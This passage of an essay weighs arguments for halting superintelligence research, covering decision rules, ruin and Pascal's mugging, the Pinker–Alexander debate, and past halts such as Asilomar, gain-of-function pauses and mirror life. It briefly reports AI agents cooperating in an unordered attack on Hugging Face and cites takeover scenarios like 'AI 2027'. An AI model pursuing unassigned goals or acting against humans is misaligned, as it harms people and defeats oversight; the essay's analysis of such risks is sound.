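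A rival rule, minimax regret, takes lost gains into account. The regret of a choice is the gap between its result and the best result anyone could have had in the same circumstances, and the rule is to keep the largest possible regret as small as possible. Bostrom's figures for the life expectancy of people now alive show how much the choice of rule matters:

| Choice | Years if AI is safe | Years if AI is fatal | Worst result | Largest regret |
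| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build | 1,400 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Ban | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,360 |

Maximin favours the ban, because 40 years is better than none. Minimax regret favours building, because people would lose 1,360 years by banning a safe AI and only 40 by building a fatal one. The table leaves out future generations. If they count, the regret from building a fatal AI is vastly larger, and minimax regret may also favour a ban.

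Nearly everyone agrees that extinction is unacceptable, but people disagree about whether a ban avoids unacceptable outcomes. If a ban could end in permanent tyranny, or leave people helpless against an engineered plague that AI would have stopped, then maximin, like Jonas's rule, may give no basis for choosing between banning and building.

Critics of a ban mostly argue that AI takeover is unrealistic, calling it science fiction. The philosopher David Resnik, whose view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, would ask whether there are scientific arguments for the threat, based on considerations such as coherence, analogy and precedent. AI has never destroyed a civilization, but since July 2026 there has been a precedent for AI agents cooperating in an attack that nobody ordered. That makes a loss of control more realistic than it was, though such an attack is still far from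 extinction. Critics who say that a pause would end in a new dark age should have to meet the same standard.

### Ruin and infinite loss

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend a much stricter rule. They apply it only to ruin, a loss from which nobody can recover, and only where the damage could spread through a whole system. They accept weighing harms against benefits for dangers such as crossing the road, because one pedestrian's death doesn't kill everybody else.

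The argument is mainly about repetition, as with the draws from Bostrom's urn. If an activity has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing ruin each time, the total chance is about 1% after 100 repetitions, 63% after 10,000 and more than 99% after 50,000. Each risk seems reasonable by itself, but anyone who accepts one for that reason will accept the next one too.

The way repeated risks add up is a good reason to worry if companies keep building more powerful AI and the danger never falls. It is a weaker reason if people face the danger mainly once, when they first build superintelligence. The total also stays small if each risk is enough smaller than the last. For example, a risk that starts at one in ten thousand and halves every time never adds up to more than one in five thousand. So people can keep taking some risks of ruin if those risks shrink fast enough.

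Taleb and colleagues wanted severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread and crossbreed, but not on small amounts of nuclear power. They said that promoting these crops to prevent famine was like urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. Farmers have now grown the crops on a huge scale for about 30 years without a global disaster. Taleb and colleagues would answer, correctly, that this record doesn't prove the crops are safe, but they never explained how a modified crop would ruin the whole world. A rule that restricts anything whose possible danger is global and poorly understood will stop many harmless things.

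They also argue that ruin is an infinite loss because it lasts forever. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, is infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. But a halt also has some chance, however small, of leading to ruin, so both options have an infinite expected loss and the calculation can't rank them.

In 2007, Yudkowsky named a version of this problem "Pascal's mugging". A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying, but if the number is large enough, the tiny chance that he isn't seems to justify paying him. Anyone could justify any measure the same way, by claiming that it would prevent a large enough catastrophe.

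One solution is to choose the policy with the lowest total chance of ruin from all causes. If a ban removed a one-in-a-million chance of extinction but added a two-in-a-million chance of permanent tyranny, people following this rule should reject it. But then they have to estimate probabilities, which the appeal to infinity was supposed to make unnecessary.

Another response is to treat extinction as a huge but finite loss. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. American regulators value preventing a death at roughly $10 million, so by their standard it would be worth spending about $80 billion to remove the risk, which is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. A 10% risk means 800 million expected deaths, and the financial cost of a ban would then hardly matter, though the deaths from delay still would. Counting future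 generations would raise both estimates of the loss enormously. The AI researchers who put the risk at 5% or more are not relying on a tiny probability, so it is unfair to accuse them of Pascal's mugging and fairer to ask where their numbers come from.

Taleb and colleagues prefer removing a threat to adding an intervention against it, because the intervention may bring new dangers. This favours leaving superintelligence unbuilt over building it to protect people from other risks. It also counts against any halt that would depend on vast new surveillance.

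### What a probability of doom describes

Deutsch thinks a number for the probability of doom reflects only the state of mind of the person who gives it. In the 2023 dialogue that Walker hosted, he treated the question as a trap. If you answer zero or one, you admit that no evidence could change your mind. If you give any other number, even one in a million, the questioner can reply that this is much too high for the end of the human race and that the risk must be avoided at any cost. The real probability depends on vast numbers of unknown future events, so nobody can know it. Deutsch would rather discuss what would happen if somebody built a particular kind of machine.

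A tiny risk of extinction justifies unlimited sacrifice only if extinction counts as an infinite loss. If the loss is finite, a one-in-a-million risk justifies a large sacrifice but not an unlimited one.

Pinker replied that people can learn about the world from numbers if they test them. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 10% likely happen about one time in ten. He cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that pundits with big ideas forecast worse than people who gather data, put numbers on their beliefs and adjust them as news arrives. To forecast a terrorist attack, for example, these people start with the number of attacks in recent years. Having to state a number, or bet on it, also discourages people from telling exciting stories. But Pinker conceded that where ignorance is "spectacular", people may be picking numbers at random.

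Extinction is hard to bet on because nobody could collect the winnings. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan got around this by paying Yudkowsky $100 in advance. Yudkowsky has to return $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. We can learn only a little about Yudkowsky's beliefs from this bet, because his decision to accept it also depended on how much he wanted the money early. Forecasters also have no track record on extinction by which to judge them. Tetlock's methods work much better for forecasting the steps that might lead to extinction, such as when AI will be able to do a certain job.

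In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%, and Hinton called this "not unreasonable". Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that the public takes such estimates seriously because they come from people who build the technology. Taleb and colleagues are also wary of specialists, arguing that nobody needs to be a carpenter to study the odds at roulette, and that knowing how to build the wheel doesn't make anyone good at the odds.

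They think doubt should make people more careful, though. Suppose the risk seems equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The average is about 5%, and nearly all of it comes from the higher figure. Deutsch would refuse to take the average. But if he is right that nobody can know the probability, an AI ban meets Gardiner's condition about probabilities even more clearly.

### Pinker and Alexander

On September 20, 2026, Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He called such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" and said that bets should be about predictions people can verify, not about who persuades an audience. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, including one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips.

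His central argument is that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. He thinks people who fear superintelligence instead treat intelligence as a single quantity of power, rising from animals to dull humans to clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He also argues that an intelligent system can know only what somebody has found out by observation and experiment. He had told Deutsch in 2023 that even a brilliant AI would have to wait for clinical trials to learn whether a treatment works, so a sudden runaway seemed remote.

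*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) answered on October 6 that Alexander's case does not depend on a theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that machines will at some point surpass humans. He thinks progress will level off eventually, but sees no good reason to expect that just below the human level.

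He also argued that abilities are correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have found similar patterns in rats and primates. The AI models that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training in those skills.

Then he went through Pinker's record. Pinker had doubted AI progress in 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022 he doubted that larger models would fix failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. In 2023 he noted that a model couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that progress would be exponential. GPT-4 could add the trophies, and by the time of the letter an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

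Pinker had already admitted some of this in his first letter. According to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, he said he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not foreseen how recklessly companies would release them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, but he thinks talk of doom doesn't help with them and wants careful engineering, independent oversight and human control. He also argues that people who tell doomsday stories confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate.

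*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), published on November 23, turned to Alexander's own predictions. Alexander had put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. He also co-wrote "AI 2027", a forecast from April 2025 in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker pointed out that 2027, which Alexander and his co-authors had called their single most likely year, was about six weeks away. However, their median dates were later, and the killing in their story happens in mid-2030, so everyone still being alive at the end of 2027 won't refute them.

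Alexander wins the argument about capability. Pinker's doubts have repeatedly proved wrong, and a machine can become better than people at most things without one mysterious power called intelligence. But Alexander's simple argument shows only that machines could become cleverer than humans. To show that they would want to kill anyone, he needs something like Yudkowsky and Soares's claims about goals.

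Pinker's point about experiments is also partly right. The need for experiments hardly limits an AI in mathematics or hacking, where a computer can check the results at once, but it could slow one down in medicine. That would weaken the case for hurrying too. If a superintelligence had to wait years for clinical trials, it couldn't prevent most deaths as soon as it arrived, and each year of delay would lead to fewer deaths than Bostrom assumes.

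### False alarms and missing survivors

Some defenders of precaution have claimed that research nearly always shows a threat to be worse than people first thought. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy replied with a list of health scares it called overblown, including those over silicone breast implants and the morning-sickness drug Bendectin. A few items on the list are doubtful, such as asbestos in buildings, but Bendectin is a good example. Its maker withdrew it in 1983 after lawsuits blamed it for birth defects. Later studies cleared it, and the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients in 2013. Pregnant American women had gone 30 years without an approved drug for morning sickness.

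AI has had false alarms too. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 because it feared people would misuse it, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

If a warning of extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it, so humanity's survival so far is weak evidence that the next risk is small. Even without this problem, a short run of successes proves little. Suppose developers release 20 generations of AI without a catastrophe. If every generation carried the same risk, that risk could still be as high as 14%, since a 14% risk would give about a 5% chance of 20 safe releases in a row. Ruling out a risk of one in a thousand with the same confidence would take about 3,000 safe releases. The risk is also unlikely to stay the same, because each generation is more capable than the last.

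We can still check whether people who predict extinction have been right about smaller disasters and near misses, which leave survivors to record them. In AI, the people who expected rapid progress have predicted its course much better than the sceptics. The attack on Hugging Face is now evidence for the prediction that AI systems would pursue goals nobody gave them. Nobody has yet been able to test the prediction that such systems could defeat all of humanity.

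It can also be right to act on an alarm that is probably false. If a halt would certainly prevent a disaster and would do 1% as much harm as the disaster, people should act on a 2% chance that the alarm is true, even though such alarms would be false 49 times out of 50. But they should still report the chance as 2%. Critics of Jonas's preference for pessimistic forecasts warn that people who give alarming evidence extra weight will end up with distorted beliefs. If a government is told the chance is 20% when scientists think it is 2%, it may halt a great deal of research that it should have left alone, and a hundred such needless halts would do as much harm as the disaster.

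## What happened when research was halted before

Biologists imposed a halt on themselves in 1974 that was probably unnecessary but did almost no lasting harm. Other halts lasted much longer, and some did far more harm. None of them is a direct test of a ban on superintelligence, but they are evidence about whether a halt in one field spreads to others and whether it ever ends.

### Recombinant DNA

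The 1974 moratorium began with work in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford. Berg's team had joined the DNA of SV40, a virus that causes tumours in some animals, to genes from the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Janet Mertz, a graduate student, planned to put such DNA into living bacteria. Other biologists pointed out that *E. coli* lives in people, so an escaped strain might spread cancer. The laboratory then dropped the plan. Yi (2025) argues in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that the experiments of Mertz and another student, John Morrow, set off both fear and excitement about gene cloning.

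Within a few years biologists could use bacteria to copy genes from almost any organism. Berg and several colleagues met in April 1974 and wrote an open letter, which *Science* published on July 26. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, they asked researchers to put off experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Other gene splicing could continue.

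The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause on recombinant DNA research the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Many scientists resented it, but Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, says it was "universally observed", though he could vouch only for research done openly. Around the same time, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons organization that later used genetic engineering.

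In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, with lawyers and reporters. They had very little data, and some well-known participants objected loudly, but they decided that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines. This ended the moratorium after seven months. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed rules in 1976.

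The rules that followed the moratorium hindered research more than the moratorium itself did. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to travel to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, Britain's centre for research on chemical and biological weapons. Their samples were contaminated, and they cloned the rat gene instead. The company Genentech succeeded first that summer by building the human gene chemically, which the rules didn't restrict, and the FDA approved its insulin in 1982.

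By then NIH had relaxed most of the rules, partly because of experiments that the rules had allowed. For example, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and found that it was far less infectious there than in the virus itself. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented danger to public health, and he concluded that the people who had seen no risk were right.

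The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research is good evidence for both sides. A permanent ban would have been a terrible mistake, since biologists would have given up the human genome sequence, several vaccines and much of modern medicine to avoid a danger that seems never to have existed. The moratorium gave up almost none of that, because it was short and its organizers had already planned the meeting that would reconsider it.

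The moratorium frightened people, as critics of an AI pause would expect. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, and members of Congress proposed restrictive laws. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Berg would not answer when asked whether he regretted speaking up. But Congress passed none of the laws, and Berg thought scientists had won the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves.

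### Gain-of-function research

Virologists also began with a voluntary halt. In 2012 two groups altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

Two years later the US government imposed a pause of its own, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. From October 17, 2014 it gave no new money to experiments that were likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. In a question-and-answer sheet, the U.S. government (2014) explained that scientists working under federal contracts had to stop, while those with existing grants were only asked to. It also said that the policy review should take 12 months. The review took 38 months, and NIH announced the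 end of the pause on December 19, 2017, in its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

The pause was narrower than people who argue about it suggest. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the pause stopped 21 projects, 10 of which officials later exempted. It covered only American federal money. In 2016 NIH decided that the pause did not apply to bat coronavirus experiments it was helping to fund in Wuhan, where Covid-19 appeared three years later. People still dispute whether the pandemic came from a laboratory or from animals. NIH says the viruses in the experiments it funded were too different from the one that causes Covid-19 to have been its source.

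Within days of the pause, scientists told a federal advisory committee that it had stopped important public health research, as KCUR's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) reported. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch countered in 2017 that experiments of this kind had done "almost nothing" to prepare the world for a pandemic. It is hard to say who was right, because half the projects were exempt, so the pause can't have held up many discoveries or prevented many accidents.

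From the end of 2017, officials judged dangerous proposals one at a time. Then in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension, and on July 20, 2026 the White House went further with the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). This bans federal funding for research that could do serious harm to society by, among other things:

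- making an organism more harmful or easier to spread
- helping it to resist treatment or infect new hosts
- bringing back one that is extinct.

Researchers whose work might fall under the policy need approval from an independent board. If they fail to report forbidden work, they can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy leaves out most research done purely on computers, and a ban on privately funded work would need a new law.

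The ban on funding has no planned end. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, an official summary, says the policy isn't intended to impede basic or applied research. But the earlier suspension stays in force until agencies have set up the new reviews, and 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports it still covers 40 projects. About half are on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

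Even Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks officials could apply the policy in ways that are "too permissive" or "too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026).

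The tuberculosis projects are the clearest case here of a halt that spread beyond its target, and they support the fear that officials with a vague definition will stop too much research. But the halt spread only from one part of microbiology to another, which is far from general stagnation.

### Cloned and edited babies

People objected to human cloning mostly on grounds of safety and dignity, and nobody thought it would end civilization. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the only live lamb from 277 attempts, and a similar failure rate in people would have meant many miscarriages and sick children. President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning in 1997, dozens of countries banned it, and the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against it in 2005.

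The United States has never passed a federal ban on cloning a baby, but there has been no confirmed case anywhere in almost 30 years, even though Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. Grace finds this notable because cloning or genetically modifying people might make countries more competitive, yet they hardly try, even without an explicit agreement. A simpler explanation is that cloning has little benefit, because a country that cloned its best scientists would wait 25 years for results it might get from good schools.

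Some laws against cloning also stopped scientists from making cloned embryos as a source of stem cells. This might have been a serious loss, but in 2006 the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka found a way to turn ordinary mouse cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells, and he did the same with human cells a year later. Researchers then had much less reason to want cloned embryos.

The halt on editing genes that children would inherit held less well. In October 2015 UNESCO's bioethics committee said that doctors should edit human genes only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and without passing the changes to descendants. It warned that doing otherwise would "renew eugenics" (UN News, 2015). Two months later the organizers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to go ahead with heritable editing before the safety questions were settled.

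In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. Their father had HIV, but clinics already had a safe way to keep a father from passing on the virus, so the editing exposed the girls to risk for very little benefit. A third edited child was born in 2019. That December a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan.

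The halt failed to stop a determined scientist with a modest laboratory, but it seems to have discouraged others, since nobody has confirmed another birth of a gene-edited baby. China has made the practice a specific crime, and Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 75 countries that prohibited it in 2020. Related research on treating patients continued, and in 2023 Britain approved the first medicine based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, for two inherited blood diseases.

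Three children in eight years is a good record for a rule of medical ethics, but the rule would have failed completely by the standard that Scher and colleagues set for superintelligence, where one failure could kill everybody. The rule may soon face a harder test, because the American company Preventive raised about $30 million in 2025 to study whether embryo editing can be made safe.

### Mirror life

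Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed. Nobody has made one, but some researchers wanted to, partly in the hope of producing new drugs, according to Chemistry World.

In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. They made the request in an article in *Science*, accompanied by a 299-page technical report. Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might grow in people, animals and plants without provoking much of an immune response. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack it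 either, and most antibiotics would probably fail. The main reason to hope it would do badly is that it would find less food it could use.

*Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, in The Straits Times, reports that several members of the group had seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds after doing the analysis. They thought the first one was at least a decade away. The synthetic biologist John Glass has said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that making one is a very bad idea (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). But nobody can confirm how dangerous a mirror organism would be without making one.

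By late 2026 institutions had taken several steps on mirror biology, but none binds everyone. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a global moratorium, and the July 2026 American policy bars federal money for creating mirror organisms. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have refused to support such work, while Britain's main research funder has only added mirror biology to a list of topics with potential for misuse. In most places, privately funded researchers can still try to create mirror organisms.

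Scientists also disagree about how early to stop. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that some would draw the line at mirror ribosomes, the machinery a mirror cell would need to make its proteins. The UK government's *Mirror life*, a note on an expert meeting, calls for a clear distinction between mirror molecules and anything that can copy itself.

In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, written for the research organization RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that governments have to act before the first mirror organism exists, because containment may be impossible after that. They expect few reliable warning signs. They want the United States to promise never to build mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is trying, and to work with China from the start.

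Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that people wouldn't get a second try with superintelligence. The campaign against mirror life has required giving up almost nothing so far, because chemists can still make useful mirror molecules. We can also conclude very little from it, since nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in those two years anyway.

### Nuclear power

American regulators never banned new nuclear power stations, but they added safety requirements, sometimes to half-built plants, and construction became slower and much more expensive. No American reactor begun after 1978 produced power until 2023, when one opened at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. That project finished about seven years late and cost more than twice its original budget.

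People feared nuclear power because of accidents, radioactive waste and the spread of material for bombs. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 gave them reason to fear accidents. But nuclear power has killed far fewer people than coal for the same amount of electricity, even including Chernobyl.

The deaths caused by the slowdown can be estimated from the coal power that reactors might have replaced. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that reactors would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but they supplied about 20%. Filling the gap would have taken roughly 1,400 terawatt-hours a year, about 70% of what coal plants generated at the time. Lucas Henneman and colleagues estimated in 2023 that soot from those plants killed some 43,000 Americans a year between 1999 and 2007. If reactors had replaced 70% of the coal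 power, they would have prevented about 30,000 deaths a year.

Peter Lang's 2017 estimate for the whole world was much larger. He calculated that nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths if reactors had kept getting cheaper and spreading as quickly as they did before the 1970s. That assumption is very generous, because technologies often stop getting cheaper.

The dispute is also about how much of this to blame on regulation. Utilities were cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast and borrowing had become expensive. Productivity on building sites also fell. And governments could have saved many of the same lives by making coal plants cleaner. After years of filters, plant closures and cheap gas, Henneman's estimate for 2020 was only 1,600 deaths. But even if excessive safety rules caused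 only a tenth of the 30,000 annual deaths, they killed many more Americans than nuclear accidents have.

Harm to economic growth is harder to find. In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, the engineer J. Storrs Hall argues that Americans would be vastly richer if their energy use had kept growing after the 1970s, and he blames hostility to nuclear power for much of the difference. But Americans spend only about 2% of their national income on electricity, so halving the price would save them about 1% of that income. This figure leaves out the new industries that cheap power would have encouraged.

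France built dozens of reactors and came to get about 70% of its electricity from them, yet its economy has grown more slowly than America's since 1980. Productivity growth also slowed in both countries in the 1970s. The two countries differ in many other ways, but if a lack of reactors had caused general stagnation, France should have largely escaped it.

### Anthropic's delay

The AI industry has so far tried only short, voluntary halts. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

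In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind "AI 2027", gave a median estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. So small an effect isn't surprising when other companies keep going and Anthropic's own researchers can keep improving their methods.

The delay could still be worthwhile if six weeks of safety work makes the next model less dangerous, but it gives the world very little extra time. Berg's moratorium was only about five times as long, but it covered every laboratory that did the work openly.

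### Stagnation, permanence and what made halts hold

| Halt | Feared harm | Who and when | How well it held | Main cost | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | New diseases, cancer | Biologists, 1974–75 | Fully, in open science | Seven months' delay | Guidelines, later relaxed |
| Gain-of-function research | A pandemic from a laboratory | US government, 2014–17 and since 2025 | Only for federal money, with exemptions | Disputed; some tuberculosis research | Funding ban since July 2026 |
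| Human cloning | Sick children, loss of dignity | Many governments, since 1997 | No confirmed births | Some stem cell research | Still in force |
| Heritable genome editing | Inherited errors, eugenics | Scientists and many governments, since 2015 or earlier | Three known births | Possible prevention of some inherited diseases | Still in force |
| Mirror life | Untreatable infections in many species | Scientists and funders, since 2024 | Too early to tell | Very little | No binding global ban |
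| New US reactors | Accidents, waste, weapons | Regulators and markets, from the 1970s | No reactor begun after 1978 ran until 2023 | Disputed; perhaps hundreds of thousands of lives | Partly reversed |
| Anthropic's next model | Misuse, loss of control | Anthropic, November 2026 | Under way | At least six weeks for one company | Should end in January 2027 |

None of these halts led to general stagnation. The United States, for example, built almost no nuclear reactors during the decades when its engineers developed modern AI. This counts against the claim that any halt will turn a society against progress.

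Past halts are weak evidence about how a much larger halt would go. There are only five cases, leaving out mirror life and Anthropic's delay, which are too recent to judge. Even if each halt had a 45% chance of causing general stagnation, there would be a 5% chance that none of the five did. Stopping a tool as widely used as AI would also probably affect other sciences more than the end of reactor building did. Recombinant DNA was a similarly general tool within biology, but its users lost only a few kinds of experiment for seven months.

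Past halts have not always been temporary. Biologists ended their moratorium when they had said they would, but the virology pause lasted three times as long as planned and later returned as a ban. Cloning has been off limits for nearly 30 years, and nobody is campaigning to allow it. The slowdown in nuclear power lasted 45 years without anyone having decided on it. It meant that more coal was burned, but nobody can tell which deaths from lung and heart disease were due to coal, so the victims didn't know they had reason to complain. The same would be true of people who died for lack of a drug that AI might have found.

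The halts held best where few people wanted what was prohibited, or where those who did had an alternative. Couples who want children rarely need cloning, and electricity companies could burn coal. It also helped if the people who could do the work agreed with the halt. Berg thought Asilomar succeeded for this reason, since the scientists had raised the alarm themselves, wanted the research to continue and preferred to write the rules before somebody else did. They also settled the matter before anyone organized lasting opposition. In 2004, Berg doubted that the method would work in disputes with strong commercial interests or deep moral disagreement.

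Companies and rival states both have strong reasons to continue AI research. Nobody was making money from recombinant DNA in 1974, two years before Genentech was founded, whereas the companies that would have to stop building more powerful AI already sell AI to a very large number of customers. Nuclear power is the best evidence that a government can slow a valuable industry anyway, but utilities lost little by switching to coal. An AI company that stopped building more powerful models would have nothing comparable to switch to unless customers were content with specialized or existing ones.

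The cases also provide much more evidence about the drawbacks of halts than about what they prevent. Nobody later confirmed that any of these halts had averted a catastrophe. The danger from recombinant DNA turned out to be slight, and if nobody builds a mirror bacterium, nobody will find out how deadly it would have been. If a halt on superintelligence succeeded, people would probably go on arguing about whether it had been necessary.

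## Whether dangerous research can be stopped while the rest goes on

No past halt has stopped research that most other sciences depend on. If most sciences come to depend on AI, a ban on it could slow almost all other research, and the new dark age objection would be much stronger than history suggests. A halt is easier to defend if it can stop the dangerous research and let the rest continue.

### Changing the order of inventions

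Suppose biologists are 10 years away from an easy way to make deadly viruses and 15 years away from a good defence. People would then be unprotected for five years. If every laboratory worked at half speed, the viruses would arrive in 20 years and the defence in 30, so a general slowdown would make people less safe by leaving them unprotected for ten years. But if funders sped up work on the defence alone by 50%, the defence would arrive in 10 years, at the same time as the viruses.

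Differential technological development relies on this reasoning. The idea is very old. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example of the Mohists, a school of thinkers in ancient China who tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states and taught threatened cities to defend themselves.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) uses clean energy as its model. A government can discourage coal while it subsidizes solar power, and people give up little because they still get electricity. A later version of the paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), proposes a similar approach for synthetic biology and AI. In virology, for instance, a funder might stop paying for experiments that make viruses spread more easily and pay instead for work on pseudoviruses, which enter a cell as the real virus does but can't then infect other cells.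 Virologists could use these to learn how a virus enters cells, but not how it spreads between animals.

In *Promise and Peril*, a reply to Joy, Ray Kurzweil (2000) agreed about the dangers but made a narrower proposal, because he thought that abandoning whole fields would drive them underground. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers would give up machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment and machines that carry their own instructions for copying. A nanomachine would have to get those instructions from a secure central server. The rest of nanotechnology would continue, and researchers would develop defences that worked like an immune system. Kurzweil pointed out that antivirus software had kept the damage from computer viruses to far less than 0.1% of the benefit of computers and networks.

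But Kurzweil admitted that the server design is impossible in living things, because they carry their own DNA. So his best example of a fine-grained halt doesn't work for engineered germs, which he and Joy both expected to arrive before dangerous nanomachines.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his version defensive acceleration, or d/acc. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he wants to speed up vaccines, air filters, ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs, tests of waste water for new diseases, and more secure phones and software, and to discourage technologies that favour attackers. He also argues that making vaccines faster would reduce governments' need to restrict people's movements, and that a more secure internet would reduce their need to invade people's privacy to catch hackers. This partly answers the fear that protecting the world from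 dangerous inventions would require censors and constant surveillance.

This plan suits superintelligence poorly, and Buterin considered halting that research outright. In nine online polls he ran, most people said they would rather delay highly advanced AI by ten years than let any single company, government or international body monopolize it. He asked whether a ban on research into extremely advanced AI, perhaps with exceptions for medicine, might be more popular than licensing. Bitcoinist reported that he later suggested cutting the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. A cut that large would not single out dangerous research, since it would also take computers away from people designing vaccines.

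### Telling defence from attack

All three proposals need somebody to say which research is dangerous. The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, one of Joy's critics, thought people couldn't do this even with hindsight. According to Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he asked whether cars had been good or bad for society overall, and said that nobody could tell even after more than 50 years. But people can see that seat belts protect passengers without deciding whether cars have done more good than harm. Differential technological development requires only this easier kind of judgement, at least for finished products.

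Basic research is much harder to classify. *Social Control of Technological Risks* summarizes a dilemma described by the historian David Collingridge. Early on, people know too little about a technology's harms to control it well, and by the time they know enough, industries and customers usually depend on it. The mathematician John von Neumann was even more pessimistic in a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes. He thought useful and harmful techniques were so close together that nobody could "separate the lions from the lambs".

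Some examples support him. Australian scientists who wanted to make mice infertile added a gene to the mousepox virus, and the new virus killed mice that normally resist the disease, including some vaccinated ones. Nielsen mentions the fear that somebody might do the same to smallpox. The transformer is an even better example. Google researchers invented it in 2017 to translate between languages, so a regulator who allowed only narrow AI would probably have approved it, and it became the basis of ChatGPT.

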